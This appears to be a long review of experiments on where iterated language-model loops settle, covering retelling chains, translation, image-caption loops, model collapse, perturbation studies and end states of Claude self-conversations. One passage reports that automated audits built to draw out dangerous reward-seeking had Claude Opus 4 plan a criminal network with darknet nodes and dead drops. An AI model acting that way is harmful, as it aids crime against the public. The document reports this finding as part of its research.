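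The number of inline comments per file fell from 1.3 to 0.2 in two versions and rose from zero to about 0.2 in the version that started without comments, so it approached the same value from both sides. This is better evidence of an attractor than the number of methods per file, which rose to about 6 in all three versions but started at 3.1 in each.

As with paraphrasing, the instruction affected whether the loop settled. When the prompt emphasized naming variables and methods, the model kept renaming things on about 20% of lines even in the later rounds. A general request for readability allows the model to leave good code alone, while a request for better names seems to lead to another change every time.

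Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran much longer loops in *Mutation Without Variation*. Some systems search for better programs by having a language model repeatedly modify, or "mutate", the best ones found so far. To study mutation alone, the researchers removed selection by accepting every valid program for 300 steps. The programs were written in a small artificial language and controlled an agent in a grid world.

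Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and skeletons each run visited. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but replaces details such as "left" or "move forward" with placeholders. The table gives averages over 30 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for each of four instructions, with ordinary random mutation for comparison.

| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
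| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random mutation without a language model | about 270 | about 143 |

In a broader test with 50 instructions and three starting programs, 87% of runs visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Models differed as much as instructions did. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 distinct programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301, with no repeats. These comparisons are based on one run for each model and instruction.

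A low count shows that a run was confined, but not that anything attracted it. Runs under the "small mutation" instruction averaged 1.7 skeletons, so most hardly left their starting structure, as one would expect from small changes. The count could also depend heavily on the size of the starting program. A request for "minor modifications" led to 4 different programs from the small starting program, 11 from the medium one and 224 from the large one, which offers many more details to change. Because the counts describe single runs, they can't show whether runs from different programs end up in the same place.

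In one run, the program changed for a while and then alternated between two versions for most of the 300 steps. Plots of the distances between steps often showed the same checkerboard pattern that Wang and colleagues found for paraphrases. In some runs, however, the program stayed almost unchanged for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different form, and got stuck again. These forms are metastable states, and a researcher who stopped the run earlier could easily have mistaken one for the final state.

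## What survives a long chain of retellings?

How much of a text survives depends largely on the instruction. The main points can survive when a model rephrases a text 50 times in a row, but they can vanish when the model repeatedly continues its own output. This loss alone does not show an attractor, because texts that have lost their original content may still end up different from one another.

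### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed a design from research on human culture, in which each person in a line retells the previous person's version. They gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. Each copy read only the latest text, so this is a replace loop.

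The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Six models worked on three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. Each combination of model, task and text had five runs.

One starting text was an angry comment to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at his service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the text was still about ending a friendship over those remarks. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an appeal for authentic human connection, and after 50 continuations, it had become a eulogy for a dear friend.

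Perez and colleagues scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty approximates the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. For each property, they then fitted a line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

*final score* = *I* + *s* · *initial score*

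As in the linear model of return, a slope *s* between −1 and 1 implies an equilibrium. Here it is at *I*/(1 − *s*), where *I* is the intercept. They call this value the attractor's position and 1 − *s* its strength. If *I* is 0.48 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, the position is 0.8 and the strength is 0.6.

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but this is weak evidence because noise in the initial scores also lowers the slope. The differences between conditions are more informative. Attraction was strongest in the continuing task, where it was 0.22 to 0.42 higher than in rephrasing (95% credible interval), and taking inspiration fell in between. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for any other property.

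The continuation task itself favors attraction, because the model outputs only the new passage and the original text is gone from the input after one step. But Perez and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B to write a text inspired by the previous one, with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Allowing larger changes led to stronger attraction for every property except length, which supports their view that looser instructions strengthen attraction.

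A high strength can also arise without feedback, for example if a model never writes anything toxic. To check for effects beyond the first step, Perez and colleagues compared the scores after one generation with the scores after later generations. In most cases the difference grew along the chain, especially for the two looser tasks. In the inspiration task, for example, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama-3-8B at first, but after nine generations Llama-3-8B was much less toxic.

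The fitted line also allows only one attractor. Suppose half the chains end at a positivity of −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of where they started. The line would then be flat at 0, giving a strength of 1 and a position of 0, where no chain ended. Positivity did split into two peaks for both Llama models, so their estimated positions may describe texts that those models rarely write.

### Losing the facts

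Repeated translation can make a text lose its content without moving it toward any particular new content. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, using 150 texts from each of three collections. To measure factuality, they split each output into small claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original.

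One news story reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus in the retelling was fined $50,000 after a rock fell from it. By the fiftieth, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car that a rock had hit.

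Facts survived translation through French much better than through Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text in some languages, though French is also closer to English. When each round passed through both languages, with one of two models chosen at random for each translation, factuality was only 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Two more complicated chains also ended at 0.04.

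The texts ended with the same score because almost nothing in them matched their originals. This doesn't show that the texts converged, since 150 news stories that had turned into 150 different false ones would get the same score.

The loss is not inevitable, either. With English and French at a temperature close to zero, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. We would expect this if nearly greedy decoding soon led to a fixed point or a short cycle. Higher temperatures and looser prompts made the loss worse.

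### Loops that pass through pictures

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, compared where different runs ended. In each round, an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt. They started from 100 prompts selected to be as dissimilar as possible and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

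One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the last descriptions differed from their opening prompts about as much as two unrelated opening prompts differed from each other. Yet the final pictures kept showing what Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music", such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors.

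This is better evidence of attraction than the translation results, because runs from very different starts reached similar motifs. But the widely quoted figure of 12 motifs comes from a clustering method that divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher requests, and a rule of thumb set that number, so it is not a count of attractors. The same procedure gave 14 to 20 groups when applied separately to the 100 runs at each temperature, although a subset can't contain more motifs than the full set of 700 runs. The instruction for LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have contributed to the style.

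The motifs are not permanent either. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, some runs of up to 1,000 rounds settled on a motif after about 100 rounds, then suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Metastable states behave this way, but Hintze and colleagues didn't study the long runs systematically, so we don't know how long a run typically stays on one motif.

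As with paraphrases, small changes between rounds don't alone show that such a loop has settled, because slow drift also produces them. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that similarity between consecutive pictures generally exceeded 0.75 from the second round onward. Based only on this, the researchers concluded that the loop converges rapidly and used a single round in their main experiments.

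### Why a chain might reveal its learners' biases

In iterated learning, each learner infers a language from the previous learner's speech and then produces the speech that the next learner hears. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that learners combine what they hear with a prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. If each learner picks a language at random according to its posterior, the distribution of languages that learners pick converges to the prior as the chain grows.

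Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner starts with a prior of 80% for A. A speaker of A says "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise, while a speaker of B says "b" 90% of the time. Each learner hears one word.

If the word is "a", the weights for the two languages are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the posterior for A is 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%. If it is "b", the weights are 0.08 and 0.18, and the posterior for A is 30.8%. A learner taught by a speaker of B therefore adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 37.4%. After a speaker of A, the probability is 90.6%. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that a learner speaks A:

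| Generation | First speaker uses A | First speaker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90.6% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

Both columns approach 80%, so the prior is the chain's stationary distribution. Any single chain keeps switching between the languages.

Clearer speech slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. If speakers use their own language's word 99% of the time, the distance from 80% halves every 11 generations instead of every 1.1.

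The result also depends on how learners choose. If each one adopts the most probable language instead of sampling, hearing "a" always leads to A and hearing "b" always leads to B. The chain then spends half its time in each language, despite the 80% prior for A. With a prior of 95%, A is the more probable language even after "b", so every learner adopts it.

Human chains fit the theory in at least one case. Hintze and colleagues recount that people who learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers drifted toward simple forms, such as a straight rising line, whatever the first person had seen. For language models, the prior is hard to measure independently of the chain. If researchers define the model's prior as whatever the chain ends on, no result could contradict the theory. Perez and colleagues don't assume that models have priors in the human sense, and they define an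 attractor only by the fitted recurrence.

### Repeating the training as well

The model's weights stay fixed in all the loops so far, but in model collapse each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat this as iterated learning. They started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each on 50,000 passages generated by the previous one. Every generation started from the original base model, as each human learner starts with the same prior. They ran each condition five times with different random seeds.

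The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Guo and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the change per generation and found a rate of about 0.18. At that rate, each generation's change would be 84% of the previous one's (e^−0.18), and 95% of the convergence would be complete by generation 17. They conclude that the runs approached a well-defined attractor.

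Other results in the paper make that conclusion premature. The share of regular verb forms, which grows when a model writes "wringed" for "wrung", rose by 0.02 in the first generation and by about 0.023 per generation over the last three. At a rate of 0.18, the later changes should have been about a quarter of the first. The falling divergence is also ambiguous, because all five runs began with similar text. When rare words and constructions disappear from every run, the runs can differ in fewer ways, even if nothing draws them to a common point.

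Guo and colleagues' test is more convincing because it used a different starting point. They generated artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar and measured how consistently similar meanings had similar sentence structures. Over ten generations, this score fell from 0.52 to 0.33 for the artificial text and from 0.41 to 0.31 for the ordinary text. The scores ended closer together, but both were still falling.

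Filtering the training data slowed the process. In one condition, a larger model scored the passages by how well they supported question answering, consistent inferences and accurate summaries, and only the best 70% were used for training. The fitted rate dropped to about 0.09, at which 95% convergence would take about 33 generations, twice as long as without the filter. Keeping a random 70% made no significant difference, so the slowdown didn't come from using less data. Each generation still moved the text toward the model's habits, but the filter removed many of the passages in which those habits had damaged the content.

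The filter may also have changed where the chain settled. With the filter, the structure score was 0.49 in generation 3 and 0.48 in generation 10, far above the 0.31 without it. If the model's habits and the filter push the text in different directions, the chain can settle where the two balance.

### Does an attractor explain anything?

Dan Sperber developed cultural attractor theory to explain why beliefs and stories remain recognizable although people rarely copy them exactly. He proposes that people reconstruct what they hear and tend to change it in similar directions. Anthropologists have debated this process and the term "attractor" for decades.

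Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, illustrate this with a model of how many cigarettes people smoke per day. Learners tend to shift what they observe toward 5 or 25, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. An earlier model by Henrich and Boyd had implied that such preferences, which are a form of selection, determine the outcome on their own. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic and find that both attraction and selection affect the outcome. The filter in model collapse corresponds to selection in this model.

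Sperber himself denied that attractors are causes. In a passage quoted by Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, he writes that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything" and that naming one is not a causal explanation. It summarizes a pattern and tells researchers to look for the factors behind it. Buskell adds that researchers have used the word for four different tendencies, each of which has a counterpart in the experiments on language models:

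| Meaning of "attractor" | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Individuals change things in a patterned way | A learner's probabilities of switching between A and B |
| Variants cluster around a point | Lighthouses and cathedrals in the picture loops |
| A variant becomes more common | Regular verb forms in model collapse |
| Variants settle at an equilibrium | The position that Perez and colleagues calculate |

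The four don't always occur together. In the smoking model, strong selection makes people cluster around 10 cigarettes even though individual changes still tend toward 5 and 25. Similarly, the growing number of regular verbs shows a direction of change but not yet an equilibrium.

Critics also worry that the concept of attraction has become too broad. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) points out that defenders of the concept now apply it to all cultural change. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) accepts much of this and describes selection as a special case of attraction. This makes the theory general, but if every change counts as attraction, the label doesn't explain any particular change.

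The same applies to language models. Saying that a comment became a eulogy because of a positivity attractor only restates that chains of this kind become positive. Describing the pattern as an attractor can still be useful if it predicts new results. For example, Perez and colleagues estimated attractor positions from the first ten generations and judged by eye that they matched the texts after 50 generations.

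The best evidence about what produces the pattern comes from experiments that change one factor at a time. Giving the model more freedom strengthened the attraction. Perez and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved the attractor positions for length and difficulty and seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity. In the picture loops, the choice of model that described the images accounted for 13.6% of the variation in step size and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%, so the descriptions probably matter more than the drawing.

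Hintze and colleagues suspect that the lighthouses come from the photographs people take and post online, but this has not been tested. They propose varying the training data to see whether the motifs change.

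## Does a settled loop return after a disturbance?

Most of the experiments on rewriting and retelling show where runs end, but not what keeps them there. Finding out whether a settled run would return requires disturbing it, as when someone added 0.1 to the calculator's display and it went back to the number it had settled on. In a language model loop, the disturbance can be a piece of text from outside the loop. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt in their paraphrase loops, which instead tests how much a pattern depends on the instruction.

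Kaplanski disturbed loops in this way. Of the runs that moved, only about a fifth had by the end returned to where they were before. Some of his other conclusions, including those about memory, go further than his figures support.

### How the experiment worked

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, numbered 0 to 29, at a temperature of 0.8. Each step added about 600 characters to the transcript. At step 15, the program replaced the model's output with foreign text, then let the loop continue. The foreign text came from late in another run of the same loop with a different kind of opening. Its length, which Kaplanski calls the dose, ranged from 20 to 400 tokens, with 200 runs at each dose.

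To locate each run, he embedded the last 4,000 characters of its transcript and grouped the embeddings from all runs into 12 clusters. By another model's assessment, the clusters differed more in style than in topic. They included sentimental stories, policy discussions and technical tutorials.

Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin with the same opening and settings. Kaplanski distinguishes four measures:

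- Raw switching: the run ends in a different cluster from its twin.
- Net switching: the raw switching rate minus the stochastic floor.
- Escape: the run changes cluster at the injection and ends outside its original cluster.
- Staying: the run changes cluster at the injection and ends in the cluster it moved to.

### Many runs move, but many would have moved anyway

These are the results for a loop that keeps only the last 12,000 characters of its transcript:

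| Tokens injected | Raw switching | Net switching | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

In fitted curves, half of the runs switch at a dose of about 40 tokens, or two sentences. This figure overstates how easily the loop is redirected, because undisturbed pairs already differed 34.7% of the time. The disturbance added at most about 32 percentage points to that rate.

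The estimate of 40 tokens is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. The openings came from only five families, which responded differently from one another. In a smaller experiment with ten runs per family at each dose, 200 tokens switched nine philosophical runs but only three creative runs.

The kind of text mattered too. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, text from another run switched 54% of runs, while an unrelated encyclopedia-style paragraph switched 24% and a string of random words switched 18%. The last two rates are below the floor from the main experiment, so unrelated text probably had little effect on where the loop ended. This comparison is rough because Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately for each experiment.

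He also tested conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful assistant. After five tokens of unrelated text, 62% of runs switched, and larger amounts didn't consistently raise the rate. Five tokens is only about four words, so much of this switching is probably ordinary divergence between conversations.

Injecting 80 tokens switched 78% of conversations at step 15 but only 52% at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as the conversation becoming harder to redirect. However, a run disturbed at step 25 has only four more steps to diverge from its twin. In the continuation loop, the timing made almost no difference.

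### About a fifth of the runs come back

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. At the end, 32 of them were in the new cluster, 13 were back in the original one and 24 were in some other cluster, so 56 of the 200 runs (28%) escaped. Kaplanski reports about 36%, which is impossible under his definition because only 34.5% of the runs changed cluster at the injection.

Of the 69 runs that left their original cluster, 13 (19%) came back. If the 69 had scattered evenly over the 12 clusters, about six would have landed in their original cluster by chance. Some clusters are more common than others, so the chance figure could be higher, and the 13 returns are only weak evidence of a pull back to the original cluster. Undisturbed runs can also change cluster, and the escape and staying rates do not correct for this.

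Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a loop that kept its full history, and extended the doses to 3,000 tokens. The last column below follows from his figures for movement and escape.

| Tokens injected | Moved at the injection | Escaped | Stayed | Came back, as a share of those that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% | 24% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% | 22% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% | 19% |
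| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% | 23% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% | 19% |

The share of runs that escape the loop passes 50% when the disturbance is about 400 tokens long and levels off at 75–80%. The share rises because longer disturbances push more runs out of the loop, while about a fifth of those runs return at every length.

High doses also move a run to a new cluster almost automatically, because the injected text is part of what gets measured. A token is about four characters long, so 400 tokens fill 40% of the 4,000 characters that Kaplanski measures right after the injection, and 1,000 tokens fill all of them. At 1,000 tokens or more, the run's "new cluster" is therefore the cluster of the injected text.

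### Does a longer memory make the change last?

Kaplanski concludes that a settled loop does return after a disturbance. His explanation is that the loop with limited memory drops the foreign text within 10 to 15 steps, and the model then returns to its earlier tendencies.

His numbers don't support this at 400 tokens. The foreign text is about 1,600 characters long and the 14 steps after the injection add about 8,400, so the foreign text is still within the 12,000-character limit when the run ends. The limit has instead removed the opening and several early outputs.

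The two experiments also differed before the limit could have had any effect. At the injection, the transcript was still shorter than 12,000 characters, so both loops had the same memory. Yet 34.5% of runs moved in one experiment and 68% in the other. Among the runs that moved, the outcomes were almost the same:

| Memory, at 400 tokens | Moved at the injection | Escaped, of those that moved | Stayed, of those that moved |
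|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 34.5% | 81% | 46% |
| Full history | 68% | 78% | 43% |

The whole difference in escape therefore comes from how many runs counted as moving at all. If Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately for the two experiments, that could explain part of the difference. Memory may still matter in longer runs, where the foreign text does drop out, but this comparison doesn't show it.

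### Why replace loops look fragile

Kaplanski also disturbed two replace loops, one that paraphrased a text and one that summarized it and then negated the summary. Between 94% and 100% of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their twins, even when the foreign text was a string of random words.

The update rule explains most of this. In a replace loop, foreign text that replaces the output becomes the entire next state, so the disturbance effectively starts a new run from a different text. The result is still evidence about convergence, because an attractor shared by all texts would have brought the new run to the same place as the old one. In the paraphrase loop, texts instead stayed grouped by their original topic.

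Kaplanski let the model read the foreign text for one step but kept its own output as the next state, to separate the model's response from the overwriting. The table gives raw switching for 50 runs per condition.

| Loop | Tokens | Foreign text replaces the output | Model only reads the foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue (append) | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue (append) | 200 | 70% | 36% |
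| Paraphrase (replace) | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase (replace) | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate (replace) | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate (replace) | 200 | 92% | 12% |

In the continuation loop, the rates of 36% and 40% are close to the 35% floor, so reading the foreign text once had little lasting effect. The replace loops' rates of 12% to 32% are harder to interpret because Kaplanski measured no floor for them. For example, if two undisturbed paraphrase runs also differ 18% of the time, reading 200 tokens of foreign text had no effect.

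Low switching is not evidence of return either, because the foreign text may have had no effect on the model's next output. An experimenter would first have to show that the text changed the run's course.

### A dip that shrank when the runs continued

In the full-history experiment, 51% of runs stayed in the new cluster after a 1,500-token push, 32% after a 2,000-token push, and 41% after a 3,000-token push. It would be strange if a medium-sized push had a less lasting effect than a smaller or larger one.

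At these doses, Kaplanski had to join foreign passages from several runs, which might have pulled the loop in different directions. He first checked this by repeating a single passage instead, and the rates were nearly the same, at 44%, 32% and 40%.

The timing of the measurement explained about half of the dip. Right after such a large injection, the measured text consists of the injected passages, whereas at the end it consists of the model's own writing. When Kaplanski recorded the new cluster three steps later, the dip shrank from 14 percentage points to 6.5. (He measures it as the distance between the rate at 2,000 tokens and the average of the other two.)

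He then continued the runs for another 50 steps and sorted the new texts into the original clusters:

| Tokens injected | In the new cluster at step 29 | In the new cluster at step 79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 51% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 46% |

The dip shrank from 14.3 points to 3.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero with about 100 runs per dose. The table shows that the 2,000-token runs mostly caught up with the others, although Kaplanski writes that they did not.

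The increase from 31% to 46% also means that some runs were outside the new cluster at step 29 and inside it at step 79. "Staying" therefore includes runs that left and came back. Many runs were still moving between clusters at step 29, so their position then was only an end state.

### How far the results reach

One researcher, Kaplanski, ran these experiments, and nearly all the numbers come from one small model. Kaplanski repeated part of the work with GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. Text from another run again switched more runs than random words did (38% versus 18%). The repetition did not cover the stochastic floor, escape, staying or the test in which the model only reads the foreign text.

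Another weakness is that the number of clusters was set in advance, as with the motifs in the picture loops, so it is not a count of attractors. A run near a dividing line can switch clusters after a tiny change, while another can move a long way without switching. Using a method that looks for dense regions and needs no preset number of groups, Kaplanski found only two groups in the continuation loop. Some of the switches among the 12 clusters may therefore be small movements within one large region.

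The results depend on the clustering method and on how much text is measured. For the loop with limited memory at 400 tokens, the share of runs that stayed was 10% with four clusters, 16% with 12 and 39.5% with the density method. With 12 clusters, the share rose to 27% when Kaplanski measured only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters. All of these shares are below 50%, but they vary too much to give one reliable rate.

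A researcher could avoid using clusters by measuring the distance between a disturbed run and its undisturbed twin at every step, and comparing it with the distance between two undisturbed twins. If the loop returns, the first distance should shrink until it matches the second.

Researchers can also locate the boundary of a basin directly, at least in a loop without sampled text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) ran a continuous feedback loop at 17 temperatures on each side of a suspected boundary, some extremely close to it. The loop ended in one repeating orbit below the boundary and in another above it. Theory also predicts that a loop starting closer to the boundary will take longer to move away, by 25.74 steps each time the distance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. The measured values were 25.78 and 25.75 steps.

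Other work tests for return more or less directly. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, look for attractor-like behavior in where conversations settle, while the forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes a simple method for finding a model's settled patterns and testing their stability. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its text. A disturbance at any step could make a correct answer go wrong, but correcting a false one took intervention over several steps. How well a run withstands a disturbance may therefore depend on which state it is in, and an average over many runs, like Kaplanski's, would hide such differences.

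## Where do two copies of a model end up when left to talk?

Each model tends to end up in much the same place every time, but that place differs between models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted from discussing consciousness to expressing gratitude and then to spiritual language. Later Claude models traded single emojis or kept saying goodbye, and two copies of GPT-5.2 designed procedures that nobody had asked for. Researchers have counted such end states across hundreds of conversations. However, most of these conversations stopped after 30 turns, and few experimenters have disturbed a conversation that had reached an end state to see whether it returns there.

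### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness. The copies also often used Sanskrit, messages made of emojis, and blank space standing for silence. At the end of one conversation, both copies write "Namaste", then one sends "[Silence]" and the other "[Perfect stillness]".

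Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It had not trained the model to behave this way, and the same pattern had appeared in other Claude models.

The two copies turned to the subject of consciousness in 90–100% of conversations. This happens before the bliss state and is a much easier criterion to meet. Anthropic gives no percentage for conversations that reached the bliss state, only "most". The 90–100% figure is often misapplied to this later stage. *Primers • Claude 4* gives it as the share of conversations that entered the bliss state, and *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts that share at about 100%.

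For Opus 4 the true share may still be high. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls that basically all of them went from consciousness to spirals of gratitude and then to something like the bliss state. Anthropic's word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns point the same way:

| Word or emoji | Conversations that contain it | Average uses per conversation |
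|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 |
| 💫 | 65.5% | 29.5 |
| 🙏 | 42.5% | 13.1 |
| 🌀 | 16.5% | 15.0 |

These counts measure vocabulary across each whole conversation, so they don't show where it ended. The averages can also mislead. An average of 15 spirals per conversation comes to 3,000 across 200 conversations, but 2,725 of them appeared in a single conversation. The other 199 averaged about 1.4 each.

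Opus 4 also entered the bliss state in conversations that began on different subjects. In automated audits that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one audit meant to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, the model began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and dead drops, and finished with "The gateless gate stands open."

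This is better evidence of attraction than the open-ended conversations, because the starting texts had nothing to do with spirituality. But 87% of the audits did not reach the state in 50 turns. Perhaps only some conversations can reach it, or perhaps nearly all would if they ran long enough. If each conversation had a constant 0.28% chance per turn of reaching the state, 13% would reach it by turn 50 and 43% by turn 200, so longer audits could help show which explanation is right.

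### How the pattern changed between Claude models

In 2025, Anthropic had seen no other state comparable to bliss. A year later it had several. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of a series of Claude models. Each conversation began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The models differed most clearly in what they talked about:

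| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of the conversations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these results, puts the share for Opus 4 at about 35%, apparently read from Anthropic's chart. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 90–100%, because a conversation can turn to consciousness early and still be mostly about something else.

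The drop from 72% to under 5% probably exaggerates the change. Mythos Preview is uncertain mostly about its own experience. In a typical opening message, it asks the other copy "What's your experience like right now?" and requests an unrehearsed answer. A researcher with broader categories could reasonably classify this as a discussion of consciousness, along with Opus 4's opening question about "what kind of consciousness or experience" its partner has. Mythos Preview discusses much the same subject with more doubt and less celebration than Opus 4 does.

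The conversations also ended differently:

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

No model from the 4.5 generation onward ended a conversation in bliss. With no cases in 200 conversations, the true rate for any one model is unlikely to be above about 1.5%, at least with these prompts. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

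Anthropic's 2026 count defines bliss more narrowly than its 2025 description did. It includes only conversations that ended in long sequences of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Earlier models also often ended by sending each other blank messages. The 2025 description treats this kind of silence as part of the bliss pattern, but the 2026 count puts it in a separate category. The 32% for Opus 4.1 is therefore not directly comparable with the "most" reported for Opus 4.

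Emoji counts, which don't depend on such labels, also differ between models. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to use stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 waving hands and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview handshakes, ocean waves and seedlings.

One conversation between copies of Mythos Preview shows how the newest of these end states develops. The copies first discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, then wrote a sonnet about it together. When they tried to stop, one promised not to reply to any further symbol from the other. The other thanked it for taking this on, and the next message was a turtle symbol. Anthropic found a similar lack of direction in all the models. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns.

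### Did bliss really disappear?

A later experiment seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the bliss state no longer appeared in the 4.5 generation of Claude models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the state in the first half of its self-conversations and stayed there, as did three models from other developers (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite).

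The two definitions may explain much of this. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, a judging model sorts each conversation into six ordered phases, and the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", both count as bliss. An exchange of single emojis could well count as symbolic compression, and therefore as bliss, whereas Anthropic gives such exchanges their own category, which by its count is the most common ending overall.

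An ordered list of phases also assumes that conversations progress toward bliss. If two models run out of things to say and send shorter and shorter messages, their conversation will look more like the end of the list than the beginning. Different prompts could also explain some of the disagreement. Applying both sets of labels to the same transcripts would show how much of it comes from the labels rather than the conversations.

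Informal observations of Sonnet 4.5 fit Anthropic's account better. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* contrasts the model's behavior with the usual pattern, in which two models elaborate on one idea in increasingly grandiose language.

### Engineers, word salad and goodbyes

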